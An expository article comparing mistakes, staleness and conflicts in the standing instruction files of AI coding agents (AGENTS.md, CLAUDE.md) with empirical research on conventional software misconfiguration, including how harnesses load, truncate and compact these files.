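# Errors, staleness and conflicts in the standing instructions of AI agents, compared with software misconfiguration

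## What instruction files are and how they configure an agent

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands and searching the web, until it has finished a task. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work on software projects. Developers use an instruction file to tell the agent how a project works. This is a plain-language text file that the agent's software loads in every session. The two common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that several vendors' tools support, and CLAUDE.md, which is specific to Claude Code. Researchers have studied errors in ordinary software settings for about two decades. Instruction files now serve some of the same purposes as those settings, but they have no schema to limit their contents, no parser to reject a bad line and no error messages.

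Nearly all the measurements concern coding agents, because their instruction files are in public repositories. Agents that answer customers or handle office work have standing instructions too, but their owners rarely publish them.

A small instruction file, for an imaginary ferry-booking service, might look like this:

```
# Harbour: ferry bookings

Business logic lives in src/core. src/web only draws pages.

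Install packages with pnpm, never npm.
Ask before adding a new dependency.

pnpm run build    builds the site
pnpm test         runs all tests, about 20 seconds

Commit format: see docs/git.md
```

Each of these lines is a standing instruction, meant to apply to every later task in the project. "Install packages with pnpm, never npm" is a rule for the agent (pnpm and npm are alternative tools for installing code packages). The line about src/core describes the code, `pnpm test` is a command to run, and the mention of docs/git.md points to another document.

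These kinds of statement go wrong in different ways. A description can misstate the code, a command can fail, and a pointer can lead to a document that doesn't exist. A rule can't be false the way a description can, but it can outlive its purpose or conflict with another rule. It also usually depends on some fact, as the ban on npm makes sense only while the project uses pnpm.

A line in a real file often mixes these kinds. `pnpm test`, with its comment, is both a command and a description, and many people would also read it as an order to use only that command. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, ran into this problem when using language models to sort 341,852 statements from such files. Zarzycki coded 60 of the statements by hand before looking at the models' labels, and classed lists of commands with comments as rules.

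### From the disk into the model's input

A language model takes in text and returns text, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. The harness does the rest: it is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and returns the results. A session is one continuous conversation with the agent. The context is everything the model receives in a single call, and it has a maximum size. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness fills that space, and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* covers the search for files. Put together, the steps are these:

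1. At launch, Codex looks in its own folder in the user's home directory. It then walks from the top folder of the project down to the folder where the user started it, and takes at most one instruction file from each.
2. It joins the texts with blank lines, the most general first and the most specific last, and stops adding files when the total reaches a limit (32 KiB by default).
3. It builds a list of messages. Each has a role, and the roles have a declared order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. A system message, the definitions of the tools and OpenAI's base instructions for the model come at the head. A developer message then sets out which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission.
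4. The joined instruction files go in next, as a message with the role of user. A note of the current folder follows, and then the request that the person has typed.
5. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In the second case the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the list and sends everything again. A single request can set off hundreds of these rounds, and the instruction file travels with each one.

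Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, it delivers the file as a user message right after the system prompt. An edit made during a session normally takes effect in the next one. Files in subfolders load when the agent opens something there. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also loaded AGENTS.md where it finds no CLAUDE.md. A file can fail to load at several points in this process, before the model receives any of it.

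The text that reaches the model has the same role as anything the user types. The Codex harness does not interpret it, so a line saying "never npm" does not make the harness block `npm install`. Whether the model follows that line depends on how its training leads it to weigh one sentence among thousands.

Besides instruction files, an agent can also get standing instructions from the vendor's system prompt, skills and saved memories. Codex, for example, ships with base instructions written for each model. Skills are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the harness loads only when the user calls for them or the model judges them relevant. Saved memories are notes that the agent writes for itself. Claude Code uses them to record users' corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of the index of these notes at the start of every session.

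An agent can follow instructions that nobody on the team wrote. Claude Code, for example, adds guidance of its own, and Anthropic advises users whose rules have no effect to check whether those rules compete with it. Anthropic says users can switch off the built-in guidance on commit messages and pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review).

### How common the files are and what they contain

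The broadest count is Zarzycki's census, which covers 22,854 public GitHub repositories. These are all the repositories GitHub's search returned on 16 October 2026 that had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), had recent activity and were written mainly in one of thirteen programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both in the top folder. The share rises with popularity, from 23.2% in the lowest tier to 59.6% of the 89 repositories with over 100,000 stars. It also varies by language, with 40.8% for TypeScript and 13.0% for C. Of the 2,388 repositories with both files, only 598 keep separate content in each. In most of the others, CLAUDE.md points to AGENTS.md.

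Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, reported a much lower figure. They sampled repositories in March 2026, used a model to screen out tutorials and toy projects, and found configuration for coding agents in 4,738 of 36,710 repositories, or 12.9%. They included repositories with as few as ten stars, which would lower the share. The earlier sampling date probably explains some of the gap too, since about 42% of the adopters in the census added their first surviving instruction file after the end of April.

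Their dataset covers eight mechanisms that developers use to configure agents. Plain-language instruction files are the most common, appearing in 4,463 repositories. Hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments regardless of the model's output, appear in 101. Developers nearly always describe the behavior they want from a coding agent in writing and rarely use hooks to enforce it.

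The typical set of instructions in the census has 818 words. A tenth of the sets have fewer than about 163, and a tenth have more than about 3,010. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are commands or pointers, which Zarzycki counts together as references. Almost every repository (98.2%) has at least one rule. Code conventions are the most common subject, followed by building the software and the agent's way of working.

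Zarzycki uses "directive" for any statement with binding force, from a strict order to a permission. Vague directives, which advice on prompting usually warns about, appear in 40.5% of repositories but make up only 3.5% of all directives. Most standing instructions are therefore specific enough to be wrong.

A bigger gap is that 74.0% of directives give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any rule. Whether a reason makes an agent more likely to follow a directive is an open question. The problem is clearer for the people who maintain the file, because someone who finds "never npm" two years later, with no explanation, has no good way to tell whether it is safe to delete.

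These shares are based on labels assigned by language models. The models agreed with Zarzycki's own reading 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43–50% of the time on its subject. Labels for the references category were especially unreliable. The check was also limited, since one person read only 60 statements.

The hand-coded figures in *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) are a better guide to the subjects these files cover. The study collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories that already used coding agents, and classified the content of a sample of 332 into sixteen types. Two people labelled each sampled file, and a third settled their disagreements.

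| Content | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Details of implementation, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Teams may rely on scanners and human review for security instead, as the researchers point out, so the low figure for security does not prove neglect. Zarzycki applied the same sixteen types to the census and estimated 28% for security, compared with 17% in the comparable part of the older sample. The two populations differ too much to treat the higher figure as growth.

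A person did not necessarily write the text of an instruction file. About a third of the instruction sets in the census show some trace of a generator, a tool, another project or an AI-marked commit at their creation. The opening line that Claude Code's `/init` command produces appears unchanged in 11.5%. The development server of Next.js, a web framework, had inserted its own block in 44 sets. Anthropic's help page tells users to review what `/init` drafts and remove anything inaccurate, but a trace in the text cannot show whether anyone did.

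### A setting and a standing instruction compared

A misconfiguration is a setting that makes a system behave differently from what its operator intends, even though the program works as written. For example, someone might set a timeout to 30, thinking of seconds, in a program that counts milliseconds. An instruction file that still gives `npm test` as the test command after the project has moved to pnpm contains the same kind of mistake. The term covers only honest mistakes, since planting a harmful line on purpose is an attack, which is a separate subject.

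Codex and Claude Code both have ordinary settings as well as instruction files, which makes a direct comparison possible.

| | Conventional setting | Standing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Example | `project_doc_max_bytes = 65536` | "Ask before adding a new dependency." |
| Who reads it | A parser, then code written to use that value | A language model, together with everything else in its context |
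| What counts as valid | A known name and a value of the right type | Any text |
| What happens on an error | The program can stop, log a message or use a default | No message; the model follows the line, works around it or ignores it |
| What decides between conflicting entries | Code with a fixed order or a rule for merging | The model, case by case |

Codex's limit on the size of instruction files is an example of a setting, a number that the harness compares with the size of the files. Codex requires only that an AGENTS.md have a name it looks for, not be empty, and fit under that limit. Claude Code warns at startup about files over the recommended length, and a developer can ask for an audit that looks for references to missing files or commands. Neither tool checks at loading time whether a line is true. A false line is therefore a silent failure, a fault that produces no error message,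 so nobody is prompted to correct it.

Precedence, the order that decides which of two conflicting instructions applies, is less well defined than it looks. OpenAI describes files nearer to the working folder as overriding earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. But the earlier text stays in the prompt, so the model receives both instructions, and "override" is a prediction that it will follow the later one. The exception is a file named AGENTS.override.md, which Codex's code loads instead of the AGENTS.md in the same folder.

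The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* gave a project's rules higher priority than a user's personal rules because the project's rules loaded later. By November, Anthropic had withdrawn this claim. The project's rules still load later, but neither set overrides the other, and Claude may follow either.

Ordinary settings are not always as reliable as they look in the table. In Claude Code, a rule file can begin with a short formal header that limits the rule to certain folders. Claude Code skips unrecognized fields in the header without an error. If the header is malformed, the rule loads as though it had no limits, and the parse error appears only in debug mode. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, lists the program's settings file as a layer of "hard runtime controls", but warns that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost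 any file on a computer regardless of its configuration.

So conventional configuration also fails silently, but the software that reads it can be made to check it. A programmer could make Claude Code reject unknown fields in an afternoon. Rejecting the instruction "Business logic lives in src/core" after someone has moved the folder requires a program that can interpret the sentence and check it against the code.

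The definition of misconfiguration is also less clear for some instructions. "The program works as written" has a clear meaning when code determines what each setting does, but nothing determines exactly what "keep functions small" does. If an agent given that instruction splits a function into forty pieces, one person will blame the instruction and another the model, with no specification to settle the disagreement. The term fits best when an instruction is demonstrably wrong, stale or contradictory, and least well when it is loosely worded.

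### Configuration or documentation

Anthropic describes a CLAUDE.md file as "context, not enforced configuration". Administrators use managed settings to control blocked commands, isolation and login, and the client program enforces these settings whatever the model outputs. The instruction file holds code style, instructions on behaviour and even reminders about data handling and compliance. Anthropic's help page recommends treating the file as "a living onboarding doc, not a spec", and Zarzycki also found that instruction files read like compact onboarding documents. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues call the files "extensive documentation artifacts" but conclude that they evolve like configuration code, and advise developers to manage them as strictly as the files that control builds and deployment.

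Whether instruction files are called configuration or documentation matters because the two terms imply different effects of errors and different remedies. If the files are configuration, a wrong line changes what the agent does from the next session onward, for everyone who works on the project. The remedies are then the same as for settings, such as validating the file, reviewing changes to it and testing before release. If the files are documentation, the text drifts away from the code because nothing breaks when it does, and the damage depends on the reader. An engineer who reads in an old README that the logic is in src/core, and finds no such folder, loses a minute looking elsewhere. The main remedy would be to remove outdated text regularly.

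Maintenance records suggest that instruction files are more like configuration than documentation. Earlier research found that developers update READMEs and similar documents far less than code. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that between 59% and 67% of the instruction files they traced, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit. Of 100 later commits they examined by hand, 92 added, altered or deleted actual instructions. Most of these changes were additions, which make the files longer. In the census, 81.8% of instruction sets had changed since their creation.

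The direct evidence that the files change behaviour is weaker. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied two projects that had added a rule requiring four-space indentation, and compared the lines that agents wrote before and after. Violations fell from 60.8% of lines to 11.0% in a project using Claude Code, and from 20.2% to 7.6% in one using GitHub Copilot. As the researchers acknowledge, two projects without a control group cannot establish that the rule caused the drop, and the 60.8% figure is based on only 342 lines. Even if the rule caused the whole drop, it influenced the agents fairly strongly but did not work like a software setting. About one line in nine still broke the rule in the first project, whereas an automatic formatter with the same setting would have left almost no violations.

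An instruction file probably works partly like documentation and partly like a set of configuration settings, depending on the kind of statement. Descriptions should behave more like documentation, because an agent can check them by opening the folder, as a person would. The agent can't check a rule such as "Ask before adding a new dependency" against the code. If that rule is out of date, nothing the agent opens will reveal it, so it should act like a setting that somebody forgot to change. Commands fall in between. A script that no longer exists returns an error, which the agent sees even if the developer doesn't, but a script that still runs and now tests only half the code returns a pass, so the agent gets no sign of the problem.

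## How often conventional software is misconfigured, and why

Researchers have studied configuration errors in conventional software mostly through support calls, forum posts and other reports from people who could not fix their systems alone. The main studies measure what share of the reported problems comes from configuration, then examine the mistakes that caused them. None measures how often a given setting is wrong, because that would require knowing what every operator intended every setting to do.

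### Configuration's share of reported trouble

The best-known figures come from a large, unnamed American storage company, where configuration accounted for 27% of all customer-support cases and 31% of high-severity ones. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) reports both figures, which come from *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011). In the slides for their talk, Yin and colleagues labelled the 31% simply as a share of customer-reported issues, so the two numbers can look like conflicting estimates. On the same slide, they attributed 25% of issues to the customer's environment, 20% to hardware failure, 15% to software bugs and 9% to gaps in users' knowledge.

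A few months earlier, Zhou (2011), a co-author of that study, reported that 25% of several thousand support cases came directly from misconfiguration and 5% from bugs. These cases probably came from the same company as the study's. If so, bugs make up a larger share of serious cases than of all cases, while configuration is among the most common causes in both groups.

Outages also include failures at companies that run their own software. Misconfiguration was the second-largest cause of service disruptions in one of Google's main services and contributed to 16% of production incidents at Facebook, according to earlier work cited in *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021). In a 2003 study of Internet services, Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed misconfiguration for more than half of the failures in operating and maintaining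 the systems. One wrong setting at Microsoft made its Azure cloud unavailable to customers in western Europe for more than two hours, as *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) recounts.

These percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless. But in all of them configuration is among the leading causes of failure in server software, and in most it causes between a sixth and a third of the problems counted.

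### What kinds of mistake people make

Yin and colleagues randomly sampled resolved cases from the previous two years. Of the 546 misconfigurations, 309 came from the storage company and the rest from four open-source systems: CentOS, a Linux operating system (60), the MySQL database (55), the Apache web server (60) and OpenLDAP, a directory server (62). They reported each result as a range across the five systems.

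| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in setting a parameter | 70.0–85.5% | all misconfigurations |
| Value breaks a format or rule | 38.1–53.7% | parameter mistakes |
| Values inconsistent with one another | 12.2–29.7% | parameter mistakes |
| Settings outside the system involved | 21.7–57.3% | all misconfigurations |
| Message that pinpoints the error | 7.2–15.5% | all misconfigurations |
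| Failure with no message | 22.6–26.7% | all misconfigurations |

A parameter is a single named setting, such as a timeout. The other misconfigurations involved incompatible versions or the choice and arrangement of components.

Some of the rule-breaking values look trivial. For example, the storage system accepted only lowercase letters in the name that identifies a machine on the network, and customers typed capitals. Other values were valid individually but inconsistent with each other. In one case PHP, a language for writing websites, was allowed to keep 400 connections to MySQL open, but MySQL's own limit was 300. Whoever set PHP's limit had to know about MySQL's, which was in another program's file. Such inconsistencies were the most common kind of rule-breaking in most of the five systems. The exception was OpenLDAP, where 69% were mistakes of format.

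The remaining 46.3% to 61.9% of parameter mistakes had legal values that did not do what the user wanted. For example, MySQL's autocommit option, which saves each change as soon as it is made, can be on or off. Leaving it on can slow the database down, but a checker that tests only whether values are legal will not flag it.

Thirteen years later, in *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger collection and sorted the cases by cause. They started from 168,054 posts and issues about MySQL, PHP, Apache, Nginx (another web server), PostgreSQL (another database), Hadoop (software for processing data on many machines) and a few others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,313. Two people then read each one and kept the 772 in which a configuration change had solved the problem and the person asking had accepted the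 answer.

In the largest group, with 272 cases, a setting depended on something the system could not access. In 178 of these, the setting pointed to something that did not exist, such as a file missing from the given path or a port on which no program was listening. In another 70, the resource existed but a firewall, a file permission or a similar control blocked access to it. A further 259 cases came from misunderstanding what an option does. One user tried to stop MySQL from accepting network connections by deleting the lines for its port and address, but MySQL then used its default port and address. The option that would have worked is skip-networking.

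Another 171 cases broke a rule of the configuration itself, and 100 involved missing or incompatible components. The four groups add up to 802, not 772, so their shares are approximate.

A program running on the same machine could check for broken rules and for missing files or ports, which together make up at most 349 of the 772 cases, or about 45%. Yin and colleagues similarly found that roughly half of parameter mistakes broke a rule, although the two studies draw their categories differently. In both studies, a large share of the mistakes could be checked for mechanically, and another large share were settings that were valid but wrong for the purpose.

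### How software reacts to a wrong setting

A wrong setting causes much less trouble if the software reports it. In Yin and colleagues' sample, the system pinpointed the error in at most 15.5% of cases. In about half, something visibly went wrong but the symptoms did not lead to the cause. Even among values that broke a rule, which should have been the easiest errors to report, the share that produced a helpful message ranged from 4.3% in MySQL to 26.9% in OpenLDAP.

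Explicit messages shortened diagnosis considerably, but misleading ones could make it slower than no message would. The customer who typed capitals in the machine's name got no useful message, and the support staff needed more than 75 rounds of communication and ten collections of system logs to find the cause.

Reported cases probably exaggerate how rarely software gives a good message, because a person who reads a clear message will usually fix the setting and never call anyone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations*, got round this by making the mistakes themselves. They built a tool called SPEX that works out from a program's source code what each setting must satisfy, and then broke those requirements one at a time. The method goes as follows:

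1. A developer marks the places where the program stores its settings. For six of the seven systems in the study this took seven lines or fewer.
2. SPEX follows each stored value through the code and records a constraint when it finds a known pattern. If the program passes a value to the function that opens files, the setting has to name a file. OpenLDAP's code resets one length to 4 if it is smaller and to 255 if it is larger, so the valid range is 4 to 255.
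3. In a second pass, SPEX looks for constraints between settings. It writes a dependency as (P, V, ⋄) ↦ Q, which means that setting Q has an effect only when P stands in the relation ⋄ to the value V. For PostgreSQL it found (fsync, 0, ≠) ↦ commit_siblings, so commit_siblings does nothing when fsync is off.
4. A companion tool writes a configuration file containing one violation, starts the system and runs the system's own tests. It then searches the logs. The reaction counts as good only if a message identifies the faulty setting by its name, its value or its place in the file.

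SPEX inferred 3,800 constraints for more than 2,500 settings in the storage company's system and six open-source servers. The researchers checked every constraint by hand and found that more than 90% were correct in most of the systems. Settings that broke the constraints exposed 743 cases in which a system reacted badly.

| Reaction to the injected error | Cases | Confirmed or fixed by developers |
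|---|---|---|
| Crash or hang | 26 | 21 |
| Early exit without identifying the error | 35 | 9 |
| Failed function without identifying the error | 83 | 13 |
| Setting silently changed to another value | 378 | 317 |
| Setting silently ignored | 221 | 4 |

In 599 of the 743 cases, or 81%, the system kept running and passed its tests while doing something other than what the file specified. For example, when the researchers set a file size in the storage system to "9G", the system dropped the letter and used nine bytes. The 81% is a share of only the errors that the systems handled badly.

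Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, alone produced 173 of the 378 silent changes. One reason was that its code treated an on/off setting as "off" unless the value was exactly "on", so a user who wrote "yes" or "enable" switched the feature off. Squid's developers quickly fixed this and many similar problems. Hardly any developers acted on cases where the software ignored a setting, which left users with no way of knowing that the setting had no effect. Perhaps the developers thought it reasonable for an option to do nothing while its feature is switched off.

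Liu and colleagues found silent failures mainly among misunderstood options, where 112 of 259 cases deviated from the user's expectation with no obvious symptom. They also give 112 as the total number of cases with inadequate messages in their collection, but some of their examples belong to a different group, so the figure is rough. It is 14.5% of the collection, well below the 22.6% to 26.7% that Yin and colleagues found. The selection method may explain part of this gap, because Liu and colleagues searched for words like "configuration" and "misconfiguration", which people have less reason to use when a system misbehaves without a message.

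### Causes in the design of the software

Liu and colleagues attributed 37 of the 54 syntax errors they studied to carelessness. But Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that developers cause many mistakes by writing requirements that an ordinary user could not guess. They found that Apache measured 20 of its size settings in bytes and one, MaxMemFree, in kilobytes. In Squid, 85 text settings were case-sensitive and 76 were not. OpenLDAP crashed if a user configured more than 16 listener threads, a limit that its manual did not mention.

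Developers' replies to their bug reports suggest why such traps remain. The OpenLDAP developer refused to change the code or the manual, saying that a value over 16 was "not a bug, but an invalid setting". Others replied that the manual covered the point, though MySQL's manual was then 4,502 pages long. One wrote of some obscure options, "Most users never adjust these values. Those who do, read the code." The storage company, which paid for its customers' support calls, was much more cooperative.

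The researchers estimated that SPEX could have helped to avoid only 24.5% to 38.0% of the parameter mistakes in the earlier sample, depending on the system. Their breakdown of the 246 cases at the storage company gives reasons for the rest. In about 31% of the cases, the settings met every constraint but did not do what the customer intended. Another 21% depended on a second program, which SPEX does not analyse, and 8% involved constraints within the program that SPEX could not infer. In 13%, the system had already printed a message naming the faulty setting, but the customer reported the problem anyway.

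The number of settings is another suspected cause. Hadoop's MapReduce component had 17 parameters at its first release in April 2006 and 173 in October 2013. Xu, Jin and colleagues compared additions with removals in four systems and found that the number of parameters grew in all four. One of them, a storage system, gained an average of 13.65 parameters per release and lost 1.87. The researchers suggest that developers may lack the knowledge or confidence to remove a setting that somebody else introduced. They trace one Hadoop setting to a discussion in which the developers did not know the right value, and one of them wrote "how about making it configurable?" The researchers searched the mailing lists and the web and surveyed 15 Hadoop users, but found nobody who had ever used that setting.

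To find out how many settings people need, Xu, Jin and colleagues examined the configuration of every customer on one version of the storage system, many thousands of them. Only 25 of the 412 parameters had been changed from their defaults by more than half of the customers. Another 223 had each been changed by fewer than 1% of customers, including 96 that no customer had changed. Configuration files that Apache and MySQL users had posted online showed a similar pattern.

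It is harder to show that the unused settings do harm. Of 620 reported configuration problems, between 17.3% and 48.5% were about finding the right parameter or working out how to set it. Among the errors where the researchers could see the user's settings, between 17.5% and 53.3% came from leaving in place a default that did not suit the system. In one Hadoop case, a user left the data folders at their default location under /tmp, which is for temporary files, and a dozen machines lost their data when they restarted.

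People who mistakenly leave defaults in place may be overwhelmed by choice, but the defaults may also just be bad. Very few of the parameters involved in these errors were rarely used. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot show whether a system with fewer settings has fewer errors, but they believe it would because it would be simpler to configure.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the problem from the developers' side. They read 1,178 commits (recorded changes to a project's files) that altered the configuration of four cloud systems between June 2017 and December 2019. Developers mostly revised settings after something had gone wrong:

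- Of 67 commits that changed the code for checking values, 50 followed failures or other problems that users had reported, and only 10 were preventive. More than half of the new checks on specific parameters were basic, such as whether a value was missing or out of range.
- Of 81 changes to default values, 50 responded to users' reports. In 19 of those 50, the default did not match the manual.
- Developers turned 169 fixed values in the code into new settings, 92 of them after severe consequences such as crashes or wrong results. They gave a concrete description of the situation that required the new setting for only 64.

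HBase developers ran benchmarks to choose a default for one parameter, but three later commits changed it again. For ten of the 32 numeric defaults the researchers examined, developers simply adjusted the old value until the reported problem went away.

Settings added without a recorded reason are as hard to remove safely as the unexplained rules that Zarzycki found in instruction files.

### Settings that stopped working

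Some wrong settings were right when they were written. Yin and colleagues found that 53.4% of the errors in the storage company's sample occurred when users first configured a system, while 32.4% occurred in systems that had worked before, with the rest unknown. First-time errors made up a larger share in the open-source systems, reaching 91.9% for OpenLDAP. The researchers concluded that complex systems are more likely to develop configuration errors after they have been in use for some time.

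A system that used to work can fail because someone edited a setting or because something around it changed, and the 32.4% figure does not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a change elsewhere can be enough. Of their 58 cases of incompatible components, 33 followed a software upgrade. In one, Apache 2.4 would not run with the installed version of its PHP module and reported an unrelated syntax error. Upgrades also rename options and change how values must be written, so a line copied from an old configuration can fail in a new version. Such settings are stale in the same sense as outdated lines in an instruction file.

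The 33 cases are about 4% of the collection. Upgrades also caused some of the errors in other groups, but Liu and colleagues do not say how many. There is therefore good evidence of how settings become stale, but not of how common stale settings are.

### Errors that nobody reports

Almost all these numbers describe errors that somebody noticed and could not solve quickly. People fix easy errors without reporting them, so the samples make misconfigurations look harder to solve, and the software's messages less helpful, than they usually are. The studies also undercount errors with no visible effect, such as a backup that has stopped running but that nobody has needed yet.

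Including only resolved cases leaves out the problems that no one could solve. Xu, Jin and colleagues add that novices probably report more problems than experts do. All the main studies also concentrate on server software, whose operators tend to have more technical knowledge than ordinary users.

The injection experiment does not depend on reports, but SPEX produces every violation it can derive from the code, including many that users may never make. Its results therefore show how software reacts to errors, not how often people make them. The complete settings of the storage company's customers come closest to an unbiased sample, but the researchers used them to count changes from the defaults rather than mistakes.

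Instruction files are easier to study in this respect, because a researcher can test a public file's statements against the code it accompanies even if nobody has complained about the file.

### Five predictions for instruction files

If instruction files behave like conventional configuration, the findings above lead to five predictions.

1. Many faults are mechanically checkable. An instruction file has no required format to break, so the typing errors that make up part of the conventional count will mostly be absent. Paths, commands and names of files remain, and a program can look these up, just as it could have looked up the missing files and ports in the collection of Liu and colleagues. It should do much worse with instructions that are possible to follow but unsuited to the project.

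2. Many faults produce no message. The silent share should be higher than for ordinary settings, because no developer can add a range check to a sentence. Commands that fail outright are the exception.

3. Excess settings cause errors. This has the weakest support, because the conventional studies show that most settings go unused and that people have trouble finding the right ones, but not that removing settings reduces mistakes. The mechanism would also have to be different. A parameter left at a sensible default usually does no harm, whereas the model receives every line of an instruction file in every session, needed or not.

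4. Values conflict with one another. Conventional conflicts often cross the boundary between two programs, where no single person sees both values. An agent's standing instructions come from several authors too. Some conventional software at least stops when it finds a contradiction, as Hadoop did when a user had pasted the same block into its files twice. A harness that joins texts together has no such test.

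5. Changes in the surroundings break settings that nobody touched. For servers this seems to be a minority of cases, with most errors present from the first use. It should be more common in instruction files, because they describe the project's own code, which in an active project changes far more often than a server's operating system or its database.

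## Instructions that never reach the model

A correct instruction has no effect if the harness never sends it to the model. The harness may look for a different file name or search other folders, and it can cut the text for length or drop it partway through a session. Ordinary code does all of this, so a programmer could make the tools report each loss, but in practice they report few of them.

### File names and folders

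Tools differ in which file names they recognize. Codex reads only AGENTS.md, AGENTS.override.md and any alternative names the user has listed in the settings. It ignores CLAUDE.md by default, and OpenAI warns that a typo in the list has the same effect as leaving the name out. Copilot's coding agent has accepted AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Google's GEMINI.md since August 2025, alongside two formats of its own, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). Zed, a code editor, loads only the first file it finds from a list of nine names. In version 1.18.1, AGENTS.md was seventh and CLAUDE.md eighth, according to a guide from Augment Code, which sells a competing agent.

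These rules change quickly. On 21 September 2026, Anthropic's help page still told users that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md. Users had been asking for support since August 2025, in a request that had more than 3,000 votes by April 2026, according to agentsmd-kit's *AGENTS.md is the file every coding agent reads*. Version 2.1.277 added support, but some sessions, such as those on Amazon's Bedrock service, did not get it until version 2.1.281. Galster and colleagues sampled repositories in March 2026 and found 909 that had an AGENTS.md but no configuration for any specific tool. At the time, Claude Code did not read the instructions in those AGENTS.md files without a workaround.

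According to Anthropic, Claude Code still skips AGENTS.md by default if it finds a CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user started it or in any folder above. The search continues past the top of the repository, so a forgotten CLAUDE.md outside the project can block the project's AGENTS.md. A CLAUDE.local.md, the file for a developer's private notes, has the same effect. A developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md loses the team's instructions on their own machine, and a colleague with the same code and the same version of Claude Code can't reproduce the problem.

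Codex never loads an AGENTS.md from below the folder it starts in. Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md only when the model works on another file there, so if the model starts by writing a new file there, the instructions presumably load after it has composed the text. Users can also give Claude Code access to folders outside the project, but it does not load instruction files from those unless the user sets a separate option.

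### Imports and path patterns

A CLAUDE.md file can import another file with an @ sign and a path. The path ends at the first space that has no backslash before it, and a path in quotation marks or backticks imports nothing. The first time an import leads outside the starting folder, Claude Code asks the user to approve it. If the user declines, it does not ask again for that project, so one hasty refusal can keep a company's shared rules out of every later session.

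Some teams make CLAUDE.md a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another, pointing to AGENTS.md. On Windows, Git by default turns the link into a one-line text file, so the model gets that line instead of the instructions. Other teams write "read AGENTS.md" in CLAUDE.md, which works only if the model opens AGENTS.md.

A Claude Code rule that applies only to certain folders has a pattern in its header, such as `src/api/**`, and loads when the model reads, writes or edits a matching file. If someone renames `src/api`, the pattern matches nothing and the rule stops loading. This is harder to detect than a stale line in CLAUDE.md, because that line still reaches the model, which might notice that it doesn't match the code.

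Some bad patterns used to cause more visible failures in Claude Code. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.207, a stray square bracket in a pattern made the model's file-reading tool fail on every file that Claude Code compared with the rule. Before version 2.1.217, a pattern with many alternatives in braces could freeze or crash the program at startup. Such patterns now match no files. These fixes were sensible, because a typo shouldn't stop all work, but they made the failures silent.

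### Size limits

Codex adds the most specific instruction files last, so its 32 KiB limit cuts off the rules closest to the work, such as those for one service in a large repository. This loss may be less common than suggested by Daniel Vaughan's *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem* (2026), which describes it as silent truncation that affects many users. The limit is roughly 4,500 to 5,000 words of English, and at least nine in ten of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census are shorter than that. Projects with many nested files are more likely to exceed it because the files share one limit. A rule in an outside checking tool, agent-sh's *XP-007*, warns when an AGENTS.md is over 32,768 bytes, but two 20 KiB files would also exceed the limit together.

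Claude Code has a much higher limit of 4 MiB for each file that loads at startup, and it loads none of a file that exceeds this. Since version 2.1.309, a smaller limit has applied to files that load later, such as those in subfolders. With a context of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), this limit is 40,000 characters per file. If a file is longer, the model receives the beginning and a note to read the rest. It doesn't have the later instructions until it reads them.

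### Long sessions and subagents

When a session is close to filling the context, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. It then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and restores the full text. Anthropic explains that compaction summarizes instructions from subfolders and rules with path patterns, because they loaded as part of the conversation. Their full text returns only when the model next works with a matching file. If the model plans changes to src/api after compaction without opening a file there, it plans without the full text of the rules for src/api.

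Since 14 October 2026, Claude Code has also compacted conversations of more than 200,000 tokens that the user leaves idle for about 54 minutes, according to Anthropic's changelog. A developer can therefore return from a break to an agent with fewer instructions in its context. Adherence is a separate problem, since it can fall during a long session even if the instructions stay in place.

An agent can also hand part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own context. Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents don't load CLAUDE.md at startup, while user-defined subagents do unless their definition turns this off. A Plan subagent could therefore build a plan around a new package without knowing that the project's CLAUDE.md requires permission for new dependencies. The main agent has the rule but might not catch the problem. Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* advises users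 to repeat important instructions in the request to the subagent, but this helps only users who know that some subagents don't load the file.

### One repository opened with two tools

Suppose the ferry-booking project has four instruction files, each with one rule:

```
harbour/
  AGENTS.md             Install packages with pnpm, never npm.
  CLAUDE.md             Ask before adding a new dependency.
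  src/core/AGENTS.md    Store fares as whole cents.
  src/web/CLAUDE.md     Use the shared date picker.
```

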